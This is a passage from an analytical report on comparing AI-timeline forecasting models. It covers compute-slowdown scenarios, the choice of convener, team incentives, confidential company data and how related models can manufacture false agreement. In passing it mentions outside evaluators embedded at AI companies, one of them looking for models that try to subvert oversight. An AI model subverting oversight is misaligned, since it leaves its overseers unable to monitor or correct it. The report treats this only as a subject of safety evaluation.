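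Whitfill and colleagues derived that time-horizon growth is strictly proportional to compute growth. Their result also applies to uplift if time horizon and uplift are both powers of effective compute, as they are in the two models' equations. Halving compute growth then doubles the wait, to 79 months. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the model, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, and find that halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The wait is then 71 months.

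| Model | Yearly software growth after the slowdown | Months to uplift 20 | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-parameter model | not modelled | 39 | not modelled |
| Kwa, software growth held fixed | 5× | 48 | 9 |
| Kwa, software growth responds at once | 3× | 64 | 24 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, with human researchers | 2.5× | 71 | 32 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, main result | 2.2× | 79 | 39 |

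So models that matched to the month in the baseline are more than three years apart in the scenario. They make different assumptions about how much software progress depends on compute. The baseline can't reveal this difference, because compute and software have both been growing fast, and any of these assumptions fits that history.

The existing evidence doesn't settle the matter either. Whitfill and colleagues' test on the Llama and Qwen families held the algorithms fixed, so it doesn't show how compute affects the discovery of better ones. Experiments in which AI companies gave some research teams less compute than others would be more informative.

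The upper end may be higher than 79 months. When Whitfill and colleagues included the slight flattening of the lines in that test in their time-horizon forecast, slower compute growth delayed a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. Actual horizons have since passed one week far ahead of the forecast, so the seven-year figure is useful only for showing how sensitive their model is to the flattening.

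The three-parameter model can't show a delay, but the AI Futures Project's full model could, since it takes a compute path as an input.

### What the teams' own code would add

The hand calculation's largest omission is feedback, the effect of automated research on the speed of further research. In their November forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher, Lifland and colleagues got mid-2028 by extrapolating the uplift that staff report, and February 2027 from the filtered full model. Feedback explains only part of that difference, because the runs that pass the filter usually also start with better research judgement than the simpler methods assume. When the forecasters also required AI's contribution to have been small in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

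Feedback also makes the starting growth rates harder to interpret. If AI is already helping with research, some of today's fivefold software growth is due to AI, and modelers have to separate that part from what people would have achieved alone. Until August, the AI Futures Project's code treated the present rate as the human-only rate, which the project says would have produced AC dates that were too early. A protocol that supplies a software growth rate should specify whether it includes AI's help.

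The teams' code would also replace single values with distributions. With software growth held fixed, halving compute growth delays an uplift of 20 by five months at the fast end of Kwa's range for 1/v and by 13 months at the slow end. A team that reported only the median delay would hide that the delay is longest in runs that were already slow. Those runs would also be affected by the slowdown in hiring and compute that Kwa assumes after 2029. The hand calculation ignores that slowdown, so the difference between fast and slow runs would probably be larger than calculated here.

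Most of the software for a real first round is already public. Kwa has released a notebook, the AI Futures Model runs on a website, and Whitfill and colleagues have a web app that turns any compute path into a time-horizon path. Each team could submit a baseline run and a run with compute halved, reporting uplift or time horizon for every year and how much later the halved-compute run reaches a fixed level of that measure. Most of the remaining work is deciding whether uplift covers coding or all research, whether it is serial or parallel, and whether "compute" means one company's training runs or everything it spends on research.

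## Who should run the exercise, and why would modelling teams take part?

The convener has to decide what "compute" and "uplift" mean before any models can be run side by side. The convener also chooses the scenarios, decides which models to admit, sets the deadlines and picks the summary figures. All of these choices can change what readers conclude.

The convener's choices can affect the results. In the hand-worked round, models that agreed to the month in the baseline differed by more than three years when compute growth halved, so a convener who ran only the baseline would have reported agreement. Thomas Kwa built the eight-parameter model by simplifying the AI Futures Model, so if a round admitted both and one more variant, their agreement could look like three independent teams reaching the same answer. Short deadlines favour models that run on a web page. Summary figures probably have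 the most influence, because many readers look at nothing else, and the convener needs written rules for them.

### AIMIP, led by one of its own participants

The most recent precedent is AIMIP, a comparison of AI models that simulate weather and climate. According to *AIMIP Phase 1*, Nikolay Koldunov of Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute and Christian Lessig of the European weather centre proposed it in late 2024. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle then wrote the protocol and led the work.

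*AIMIP Phase 1 Specification* (Bretherton, 2025) requires every model to simulate the atmosphere from late 1978 to the end of 2024, given the observed sea-surface temperatures and sea ice. Teams may train their AI only on a standard reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2014, which leaves the last ten years for testing it on conditions outside its training data. Each team submits five runs, and can add runs in which the whole ocean is 2 or 4 degrees warmer. Ai2 announced the protocol on 16 July 2025, asked for the main results by 30 September and released the comparison in May 2026.

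Six groups (Ai2, NVIDIA, Google Research, the ArchesWeather group and the universities of Washington and Maryland) submitted eight models to AIMIP. Henn explains that the organizers kept the scope narrow so that many groups could take part. They also tried to make failure less embarrassing. Bretherton told the teams that AIMIP was "not a beauty contest" and asked anyone whose model broke down partway to report how long it had run. The organizers also made an exception to their rules for the University of Washington's model, which had trained on a year and a half of the test period, and disclosed the difference.

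Ai2 entered its own model, ACE2.1-ERA5. One of its researchers, Brian Henn, trained and ran that model and also evaluated all eight. *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models* (Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues, 2024) had instead called for an independent organization to check and collate the results, so that developers can't pick the measures that make their own models look good.

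The results show no sign that Ai2 favoured its own model. ACE2.1-ERA5 underestimated the warming trend in both the training and test periods, and it implausibly predicted that the land would cool when the ocean was warmer. *AIMIP Phase 1* attributes the weak trend mainly to a rule that models could not take carbon dioxide as an input, because a similar version of the model had captured the trend before. Ai2 wrote that rule, partly because, in its experience, such inputs can make AI models worse outside their training period.

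So the rule handicapped the model of Ai2, the convener. If it had handicapped Google's model instead, Google would have had grounds to complain, and Ai2 would have found it hard to prove that it hadn't chosen the rule to favour its own model. AIMIP teams could remedy such a handicap by also submitting custom versions that took carbon dioxide as an input. Native runs would serve the same purpose in an AI forecasting exercise.

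Outsiders can check Ai2's work. The German Climate Computing Center stores the results, the evaluation code is public, and anyone can compare the standard runs (but not those with a warmer ocean) with the actual weather. Forecasts of AI milestones can't be checked against such a record, so a convener's bias would be harder to detect. Independence therefore matters more here than it did for AIMIP.

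### A proposal to open the door to every team

In integrated assessment modelling, the complaint is about which teams can take part in intercomparisons. *Towards an open model intercomparison platform for integrated assessment models scenarios* reports that these projects produced 937 of the 1,336 scenarios in the latest database of the UN's climate panel. Most teams can't simply decide to contribute to one. Stanford's Energy Modeling Forum invited teams with known models through its network. The US government funded some of them, and the others could join if they had their own money. European Union projects generally require a team to belong to the project's consortium. European models now dominate the database, which has few models from China, India or Brazil.

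The remedy is a standing platform that works roughly as follows:

1. The organizers of a new comparison send a short proposal to a central body, which endorses it if the question deserves many teams' time.
2. They publish the full protocol before anyone runs it. Outsiders can criticize it, and teams can ask for changes that would let their models take part or use it to apply for funding.
3. Any team with a suitable model can register and submit results.
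4. The results go through checks. They have to match historical statistics, avoid impossible changes in the next few years and add up correctly.
5. The organizers publish a paper and release the data.

Fujimori and the other researchers behind the proposal expect research to become less efficient, because open projects take more staff time, and they single out quality control as a heavy burden. New teams would need training and money. The platform has no dedicated fund, and the consortium that might run it lacks the government support that climate modellers get through the World Climate Research Programme. The researchers recommend a gradual change and say the field may have to reconsider its priorities if no extra money arrives.

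An open call for models would be easy to manage at first, since perhaps a dozen could take part. But Kwa wrote a model in about 15 hours, and anybody with a coding agent can now produce one faster. A convener could soon have fifty submissions, most of them variants of the same three equations. The convener could reasonably require a written description, code that reproduces at least one published result, and a named person who answers questions.

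The convener would need to apply the check on near-term changes with care. GATE's planner invests far more in AI than the world does, so a strict convener would reject the model, and the exercise would lose one of the few models that calculate investment. It would be better to keep the model and put a warning next to its result.

### The candidates

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes two tests for a body that brings scientists together. It should be legitimate, meaning that the participants are experts and other experts can easily join. It should also be credible, meaning that outsiders can trust the process to follow the evidence without pressure from anyone. Bommasani suggests NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. But NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for money, and industry is well represented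 in its leadership. It also has no particular standing with economists, whose models make up half of this exercise.

| Candidate | Its own stake | What it does well | Who might object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | built GATE and the ECI, and collects much of the data | data and modelling | teams whose models compete with GATE |
| METR | measures time horizons and published Kwa's model | measurement, and handling confidential data | economists, and critics of its ties to AI companies |
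| Forecasting Research Institute | runs surveys, but has none of the models compared here | getting economists and AI experts to answer the same questions | modellers who want a convener able to debug code |
| RAND | has published a critical review of the field | documenting assumptions, and reaching policymakers | teams whose models it has criticized |
| University forum | depends on the host | academic credit, and long experience in energy modelling | AI forecasters who work outside universities |
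| International Monetary Fund | publishes its own estimates of AI's effects | economics, and access to governments | AI forecasters, who may find it slow and cautious |
| An AI company's institute | has its own model, and a parent that sells AI | money, staff and private data | rival companies and much of the public |

Epoch AI is the most skilled candidate to run the exercise. It has the databases and people who can understand every team's equations, and it published a critical outside review of its own model, GATE. As convener, however, it would choose the scenarios for a comparison that includes GATE, and its capability index might become the scale for everyone else's results.

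METR has a similar problem, and its independence is already in dispute. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an auditor with such ties would probably have to step aside. That standard seems too strict for a comparison of forecasts, which has no power over any company, but a sceptical economist deciding whether to take part may well apply it.

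The candidates are also more closely connected than the table suggests. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has funded Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute and AI research at RAND. It also employed Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson when they wrote *Biological Anchors* and the full takeoff model. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Nikola Jurkovic, who wrote *Timelines Forecast* with Eli Lifland, now reviews Anthropic's risk reports at METR. Anton Korinek leads the University of Virginia initiative that held the workshop with the IMF, and coauthored two of the growth models.

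If one grantmaker funds both the Forecasting Research Institute and Epoch AI, choosing the institute over Epoch adds less independence than it appears to, even if the grantmaker does not dictate results. The convener should have at least two unrelated funders and publish how much each gives.

A university forum has the best record of running such exercises in other fields. The Energy Modeling Forum published its first study in 1977 and ran most of the integrated assessment comparisons of the 1990s and 2000s. Nobody has built an equivalent for AI forecasting, and a new one would take time to earn the trust of people who publish on blogs and online forums. Finance ministries would take a comparison by the IMF seriously, but its workshop in December 2025 produced no numbers, and its member governments have their own interests in what it publishes.

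### Why a team might refuse

The most obvious reason for a team to hesitate is the time a round takes. Suppose it takes six weeks of one researcher's time, which is a large part of a three-person team's year. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year with overheads, each team spends about $23,000, and ten teams spend $230,000. A convener with two full-time staff costs $400,000 a year, more than all the teams together. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that most of the money should go to the convener.

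The risk of embarrassment is harder to quantify. If a model gives absurd results when run on somebody else's inputs, those results will appear in the comparison next to a competitor's. Some teams mind this less than others. Lifland and colleagues, for example, told readers themselves how badly their model had missed the acceleration that METR reported. A company's institute or a public body might mind more.

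Teams may also be reluctant to take part because they would lose a distinctive message. A group whose influence rests on forecasting an early date for advanced AI gains little from becoming one of eight lines on a chart. A group known for low growth forecasts may not want to publish its model's results under faster automation. These teams may cite lack of time instead of giving the real reason.

### What might persuade them

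*Grants* deal with only the first problem. They should be the same size for every team and paid when it delivers valid files, whatever the results. Funding shouldn't depend on membership of a consortium, as it did in the European projects, because it then determines whose models people hear about. The convener shouldn't offer a grant to a company's institute, which won't need one.

*Co-authorship* worked for AIMIP. Until the main paper appeared, anyone who wrote a paper from the results had to offer co-authorship to every contributing group before submitting it. The main paper has 21 authors, which is ordinary in climate science, but an economist gets little credit for being fourteenth of 21, and several AI forecasting groups rarely publish in journals. Co-authors also expect to approve the text, so the teams would be helping to write the evaluation of their own models. It would be safer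 for the teams to co-author a paper describing the models and runs, and for the convener to be the sole author of the evaluation.

*Early access to the shared data* is a limited incentive because most of the inputs are already public, though the other teams' full results would be new. AIMIP planned to let participants and interested analysts use the files first, and to open the archive to everyone else after a journal had accepted the main paper. AI forecasts would be out of date after a delay that long, so a convener could offer little more than a month or two of early access.

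*The right to comment before publication* is the best way to address teams' fear of embarrassment, and it requires almost no resources. A team should be able to correct errors and publish a reply next to its results. Bommasani describes a similar custom at the UN's climate panel, whose reports can include alternative interpretations and dissenting comments. Teams must not have a veto, and the convener should list every change made at a team's request.

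A deadline for withdrawing is just as important. Suppose eight teams submit results, and the two with the most extreme results withdraw after seeing the comparison. The published range shrinks, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Teams should be free to withdraw only until the convener circulates the combined results.

None of these incentives restores a team's distinctive message. The convener can help by publishing each team's native runs under its name, with its own explanation, before any harmonized results, though this still won't persuade some groups to take part.

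### Running a model without its authors

If a team refuses to take part but its code is public, the convener could run the model anyway. This would limit the power of teams that hold out. It would also test whether outsiders can reproduce the published results, a check that Sarma and colleagues say is rare in the field.

AIMIP included one model in a similar way. The organizers wanted to compare the AI models with a conventional physics-based one, so they used results that a US government laboratory had already published. This was the most interesting comparison in the project, but it is incomplete, through no one's fault. The laboratory's results stopped in 2014, before the test period began, and they came from one run, while the other models had five each.

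The bigger danger is a run that finishes without errors but produces a meaningless result. Daniel Kokotajlo knew not to take the model's 2034 date for the Automated Coder at face value, but an outsider might have published it as a forecast. An outsider could also use old code, such as a version of the AI Futures Model from before the August 2026 corrections.

In most cases the benefit seems worth the risk, provided the convener follows a few rules. It should first reproduce a published result, then give the authors a month to object, and label the output as the convener's run of the model. It should never produce a native run this way, because a native run represents the team's own beliefs, which only the team can state. This option might also bring in reluctant teams, since most modellers would rather run their own model than have an outsider do it.

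### What AI companies could contribute

Only the companies know some of the most useful inputs, such as how much compute they use for experiments and how fast that amount is growing. Tadepalli's main objection to the November forecasts depends on this information. Outside evaluators have been working inside two of the companies since late 2026, which raises the question of whether they could supply it.

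Anthropic has quickly loosened its terms for outside reviewers. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had promised a METR team much broader access, like an employee's, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff now work with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can still require some redactions.

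Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. In METR's companion assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster.

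OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal tests of model alignment. Apollo Research has six people there for four months to look for models that try to subvert oversight. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records that it also secured the right to explain the limits of its work publicly.

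OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot is much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the four choices but agrees that the terms fall short of what Altman promised.

These evaluators are there to study safety, and none of the announced assignments includes collecting inputs for forecasts. Anthropic says it can't publicly share commercially sensitive information, such as compute and training information. A shared dataset of company figures is therefore not feasible for now, but two indirect routes might work.

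The first is to publish a combined figure. Rivals will sometimes share confidential information with the same evaluator. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that in early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave one outside body access to their most capable internal models. If all four also reported how fast their experimental compute was growing, the evaluator could publish a median. Two companies would be too few, because one whose compute grew threefold could work out from a published average of 3.5 that its competitor's had grown fourfold.

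The second route is for an evaluator to run a public model inside the company, using the real figures, and publish only the resulting date. That date can also leak the figures. Suppose METR put a company's true compute growth into Kwa's formula, kept the middle values for everything else, and announced that uplift would rise from 2 to 20 in 36 months. Anyone could solve the formula backwards and find that effective compute must be growing 16.4-fold a year. If software improves fivefold a year, compute is growing 3.3-fold. If METR rounded the wait to the nearest year, readers could infer only that compute was growing between 2.2-fold and 5.7-fold a year. That might satisfy the company, but forecasters would learn little from the rounded date.

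The first round should not use company data. A protocol that depended on it would let a company delay the whole exercise, and Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. A later round could add one optional scenario based on a combined figure. In the meantime, any team whose members have seen confidential material should say whether it influenced their native run.

### A division of roles

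No candidate is independent, technically strong and acceptable to both economists and AI forecasters. Splitting the work gets closer to all three.

| Role | Who could do it | What it should not do |
|---|---|---|
| Convener: writes the protocol, admits models, publishes the comparison | Forecasting Research Institute | enter a model |
| Steering group: approves scenarios and settles disputes | an economist, an AI forecaster and a veteran of energy or climate comparisons | include anyone whose model takes part |
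| Data supplier: freezes and documents the shared history | Epoch AI | choose scenarios or evaluate results |
| Checker: reruns public code and the convener's calculations | a university group | report to the convener |
| Link to companies, in later rounds | METR or another evaluator | pass on any single company's figures |

The Forecasting Research Institute is the best choice to run the exercise, mainly because it has no model to defend and has already persuaded dozens of economists and AI experts to complete a very long survey. It would have to hire at least one person who can read and run other people's models. RAND would be a sensible second choice. Epoch AI and METR would still enter their own models and, like every other team, comment publicly on the draft protocol.

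The main objection is that this arrangement gives the decisions to the people who understand the models least. A convener that has never built a model might not notice that its compute path includes the chips that serve customers, while one of the models is designed for a path that includes only research chips. Meetings between five bodies also take time, and AI forecasts go out of date in months. AIMIP moved quickly largely because Ai2 wrote the rules, prepared the ocean data and did most of the evaluation itself.

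The objection is right for a pilot with two or three models. Epoch AI or another capable team could run one as Ai2 did, publishing the protocol and all the files, and find out which definitions cause trouble. The division of roles should be in place before the first open round, because by then the teams will know which scenarios suit their models, so none of them should choose the scenarios.

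## How can the exercise avoid manufacturing agreement?

Even a convener with no model of its own can publish a misleading consensus. If eight timeline models give dates within two years of each other, readers will trust that result more than any single forecast. But the models may be adapted from the same earlier model or use the same data, and the modelers may have read each other's forecasts before choosing parameters. The convener can't remove these connections, but it can identify them and make them clear in its summary.

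### A family tree of AI forecasting models

Most of the timeline models are related. Tom Davidson wrote the report on the full takeoff model for Open Philanthropy as an extension of *Biological Anchors*. Daniel Kokotajlo, now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, wrote most of the framework section of Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Epoch AI built the interactive version of Davidson's model, then built *GATE* along similar lines.

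| Model | Built on | Other connections |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | earlier forecasts based on the brain | – |
| Full takeoff model (2023) | biological anchors | web version by Epoch AI |
| GATE (2025) | the method of biological anchors, plus automated research as in the full takeoff model | built by Epoch AI |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | METR's time-horizon trend | OpenAI's compute projections |
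| AI Futures Model (2025–26) | the group's earlier model, plus compute scaling as in the older models | METR's time horizons, Epoch AI's ECI |
| Kwa (2026) | AI Futures Model | published by METR; compute path matched to Epoch AI's estimates, then to the AI Futures Model's |

Thomas Kwa says in a note for METR that its parameter ranges came from other timeline models and from asking around, so a parameter that looks like an independent estimate may come from another team. The economic models from Acemoglu, Anthropic and the Anthropic Institute also share a starting point, Hulten's theorem.

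Climate scientists have studied this problem for longer. *Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) grouped models by the patterns of temperature and rainfall they produced, and found similarities among models from the same institution and among models that shared an atmospheric component. *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma et al., 2023) traced the code of 167 models and found 12 main families. According to PCIC's *Climate model genealogy and its relationship to modelled climate properties* (2024), weighting the models by family gave a lower estimate of warming than a simple average did.

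### Shared data, shared opinions and averages

Models with different equations can still make the same mistake if they use the same measurement. When Cotra wrote *Biological Anchors*, only one study, from OpenAI, had tried to measure algorithmic progress. It found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. By 2023, Davidson could also cite an Epoch AI estimate of 10 months. Over ten years, the slower rate multiplies efficiency by about 180 and the faster one by about 4,100. If ten teams had built models on the OpenAI figure in 2020, their forecast dates might have agreed closely and all been too late.

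Some sharing between models is harmless. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, point out that models should agree where observations settle how a process works, and that independence matters where they don't. Every AI team should therefore use the same record of past chip prices. But if every team also borrows the same guess about the returns to research, their models will agree on a quantity that is still unknown.

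Forecasters also influence each other directly. Kokotajlo's doubling time for coding uplift, for example, partly reflects the views of Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. Such deference is sensible for someone who wants the best forecast, but a convener who compares Kokotajlo's forecast with Lifland's counts part of Lifland's opinion twice.

An open call for models will probably attract mostly people who expect advanced AI fairly soon. Abramowitz and colleagues note that collections of climate models include whichever institutions have the resources and interest to contribute, which is why climate scientists call them "ensembles of opportunity". In AI forecasting, interest probably depends on what people already believe. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo wrote that a model this detailed is appropriate only for people who have first worked through simpler questions, such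 as whether AGI is possible at all. He had done so and concluded that AGI within a decade was a serious possibility. People who reach the opposite conclusion have little reason to spend months modelling takeoff.

Averaging can make these shared errors look like precision. Climate scientists usually give every model an equal vote, and the average generally matches the observed climate better than any one model. But Gavin Schmidt (2018), in *Model Independence Day*, reports that the improvement stops after 10 or 15 models. A simple formula gives an idea of why. If *n* forecasts are equally accurate, and the errors of every pair have correlation *r*, then their average is as accurate as the average of

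n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than two. Nobody knows the correlation for forecasts of AGI, because there are no arrival dates to measure the errors against.

*A representative democracy to reduce interdependency in a multimodel ensemble* warns that duplicate models can also bias the ensemble's average and spread, and that code shared by several models can create spurious correlations between variables.

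### What agreement can support

Philosophers of science call a result robust if several different methods produce it. Stegenga and Menon explain that the methods have to be independent, because otherwise their agreement could come from a shared source of error. Agreement among models therefore supports a forecast only to the extent that the models' errors are independent.

Wendy Parker applied this standard to climate models in *When Climate Models Agree* and called the findings "disappointing". None of the arguments she considered showed that agreement among today's models makes a prediction likely to be true or justifies much more confidence in it.

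Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, thinks philosophers have asked for too much independence. Suppose a model gives a date before 2030 with 70% probability if the true date is before 2030, and with 40% probability if it isn't. Starting from even odds, one such forecast raises the probability of a date before 2030 to 64%. A second forecast that gives the same answer has these effects:

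| Second model | Probability of a date before 2030 |
|---|---|
| A copy of the first | 64% |
| Repeats the first half the time, otherwise independent | 68% |
| Fully independent | 75% |

So a related model adds less than an independent one but more than nothing, provided it is better than chance.

Dethier's argument applies to yes-or-no questions. Agreement among models is much less useful for choosing between overlapping ranges. If every model gives a date between 2029 and 2031, the dates fit the ranges 2028–2032 and 2025–2040 equally well, so a forecaster can't use the agreement to decide how narrow the range should be.

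Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, offers a more practical test of asking what other explanation each new result rules out. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, retells Schupbach's example of the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Some people suspected a drive peculiar to pollen. Repeating the experiment with more pollen could not have ruled this out, but repeating it with inorganic particles did, because they jiggled too.

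Harris doubts that the test works for most comparisons of models, because the models usually make incompatible assumptions about the same system. The AI models do too. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, only experiments produce software progress, while in Tadepalli's, a shortage of experiments never limits it. If both models gave the same date, at least one would have reached it from a wrong account of how research works. Harris's objection is convincing for exact dates. But on a rough question, such as whether AI will do most AI research before 2035, a model with one wrong assumption may still do better than chance, and then Dethier's weaker condition is enough.

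### Three methods that gave the same date

The AI Futures Project has three methods for predicting when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive, based on time horizon, coding uplift and revenue. In August 2026, all three gave nearly the same date with Kokotajlo's parameters, so he made his forecast slightly more confident than the model's.

The methods use data from different sources. METR measures time horizons with its own tests, the uplift figures come mostly from surveys of company staff, and the revenue figures come from the companies' finances. By Schupbach's test, these differences make agreement between the methods somewhat stronger evidence. For example, if METR's tasks are easier than real work, that could explain an early date based on time horizons, but not one based on revenue, which doesn't depend on those tasks.

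Another explanation is that Kokotajlo already expected an early date and chose numbers to fit. The agreement can't rule this out, because each method depends on numbers he had to guess. For time horizon and revenue, he guessed the level that an AC would correspond to. For uplift, he guessed today's uplift and how fast it is rising, and the model inferred the level. These guesses can shift the date substantially. For example, the group's median estimates have revenue growing five- to sevenfold a year, and at sixfold, raising the revenue threshold tenfold delays the AC by about 15 months. Kokotajlo says he didn't work out the results in his head, and there is no reason to doubt it, but an experienced forecaster can sense roughly what date a guess will produce.

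The group took this risk seriously. Its forecasters admitted that they might have been biased, tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, and disclosed Lifland's one exception. Anyone can change the parameters on the group's website. The forecasters also combined the three methods as a weighted mixture, which doesn't become narrower than its components just because the methods agree. Kokotajlo added the extra confidence by hand, and only a little. Still, narrowing a forecast means choosing between overlapping ranges, and Dethier thinks agreement is least useful for that.

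The methods also share most of their modelling. Each one sets the capability an AC needs, and the same model then calculates when AI will reach it. If that model is wrong about how much AI speeds up research, all three dates are wrong in the same direction, and agreement among them cannot reveal the error. This seems to have happened within three months, when METR reported an acceleration that was very unlikely under the model.

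Kokotajlo mentions a fourth estimate that is close to the others. Progress has been about 75% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the scenario his group published in 2025. At that pace the AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. But the scenario reflects the group's earlier views, and uplift is one of the measures the group uses to grade it.

The choice of forecaster seems to matter more than the choice of method. Kokotajlo's three methods gave nearly the same result, while the August medians of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead were 26 months apart, although all three used the same model. Their medians include personal adjustments, so the comparison is rough. Halstead adjusted in the opposite direction from Kokotajlo, lowering the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60% because he found it too confident.

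A better test would be to give each method to a different person. Kokotajlo could set the time-horizon parameters, Lifland the revenue parameters and Halstead the uplift parameters, without seeing each other's numbers. They could then swap methods until everyone had done all three. If the dates still clustered by method, the agreement would be much stronger evidence. Clustering by person would mean that the results mostly reflected what each forecaster already thought.

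### Running the models twice

Epidemiologists have a procedure for comparing models without pushing their authors towards one answer. Shea, Runge and colleagues (2020), in *Harnessing multiple models for outbreak management*, adapted it from methods for questioning panels of experts. It has three steps:

1. The modelling groups work alone and submit their first results.
2. The coordinator shows everyone the results without names, and the groups discuss why they differ.
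3. Each group works alone again, changes its model as far as it thinks the discussion justifies, and submits new results. Nobody asks for a consensus.

The first round comes before any discussion because groups that talk too early tend to settle on the first suggestion or defer to the most prominent person. A poor assumption can then spread to every model.

*Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of the procedure in 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Sixteen groups ran 17 models of an invented US county with about 100,000 people. They compared four rules for reopening workplaces between mid-May and mid-November.

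One required output was the number of days that workplaces would stay closed. If they never reopened, the answer was 184 days, the length of the period, but first-round answers varied widely because groups had counted from different dates and one had given different weights to essential and non-essential businesses. After the discussion, every group gave the same answer. The groups also discovered that in several models, the rule to reopen when new cases fell to 1% of their peak never took effect, so the organizers raised the threshold to 5%.

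The second-round forecasts of infections and deaths still differed greatly. That is how the procedure should work, because the groups disagreed about how the virus spread and nobody yet had the evidence to settle it. For AI models, the discussion could sort differences like this:

| Difference between two teams | Treatment |
|---|---|
| One counts only training compute, the other all research compute | remove |
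| One reports serial uplift, the other parallel uplift | remove |
| One has a bug or an outdated dataset | remove |
| They disagree about how much software progress depends on experiments | keep |
| One lets AI reach 100% of research tasks, the other doesn't | keep |
| They disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier | keep |

After the discussion, a team should be free to change a contested parameter if it has learned of new evidence, but the fact that other teams use a lower number isn't evidence. Kwa handled this well when building the eight-parameter model. He asked Lifland why the AI Futures Model treats labour and compute as slight complements, considered the answer, kept a different assumption, and published his reasons.

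The convener should publish both rounds, with each team's reason for every change. If the dates move closer together and the listed corrections don't explain why, the convener should note that in the summary.

The procedure takes time, though not much. In the COVID-19 trial, the first results were due on 15 June and the second on 12 July, and the median group spent 64 hours on the work. It will work less well for AI, because the teams have already published their forecast dates and would recognize each other's curves even if the names were removed. The first round should include at least one scenario that nobody has published, such as a sudden halving of compute growth, so that the teams have no existing answers to drift towards.

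Discussion won't explain every difference between models. Shea and colleagues checked whether the models' structures and assumptions accounted for their different projections, and found no obvious explanation. The exercise would still need single-parameter swaps.

### Six rules, and how well they would work

*Sealed submissions.* Each team deposits its files before seeing anyone else's. The Kokotajlo case suggests that each team should also seal its parameters, with a reason for each one, before running the model. Sealing can't prove that no team saw results beforehand, because most of the code is public and a team could run it privately first. But it creates a record, which makes it harder to adjust numbers quietly later.

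Under a published-ancestry rule, each team lists the models it built on, the datasets it used, where it borrowed parameters and whom it consulted. Kwa's note already includes most of this, with a list of differences from the AI Futures Model. Climate scientists have had to reconstruct such histories afterwards, often without access to the code, so it would be worth collecting them from the start. But even a complete history doesn't show how much to discount related models, as Abramowitz and colleagues concede about climate models.

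*One model per family in any summary* is the most powerful rule and the easiest to abuse. Suppose nine models give these median dates:

| Family | Median dates |
|---|---|
| A | 2028, 2028, 2029, 2030, 2030, 2031 |
| B | 2034, 2036 |
| C | 2050 |

The median of all nine is 2030. If each family counts once, represented by its own median, the result is 2035. But someone could argue that family A is really two families, one with the three earliest dates and one with the other three, which would make the result mid-2032. These choices move the headline date by up to five years without any change in the forecasts.

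The convener therefore has to define the families before it sees the results. *Is Institutional Democracy a Good Proxy for Model Independence?* (Leduc, Laprise and colleagues, 2016) proposes disregarding agreement between climate models from the same centre unless there is evidence that the models are independent. Shea and colleagues used a milder rule that gave each group one vote, split between its models if it had two.

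The exercise should allow the families of models to differ between outputs, because how similar two models are depends on the question. Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model have similar compute paths, so their agreement about compute is weak evidence. They differ on whether AI can ever do all of the research, so agreement on a result that depends on that assumption would be stronger evidence.

*Invited dissent* addresses the shortage of sceptical models. The convener could pay for a model in which AI automates AI research but learns other work slowly for lack of data, as Tadepalli suggests it might. Someone who finds the idea plausible should build the model, since an opponent may build a version that is easy to dismiss. An invited model could widen the range of results without being any good, so it should go through the same checks as the others.

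Abramowitz and colleagues cite a climate study in which keeping only the models that best matched past data sometimes did worse than choosing models at random, because this method ignored how closely the best performers were related.

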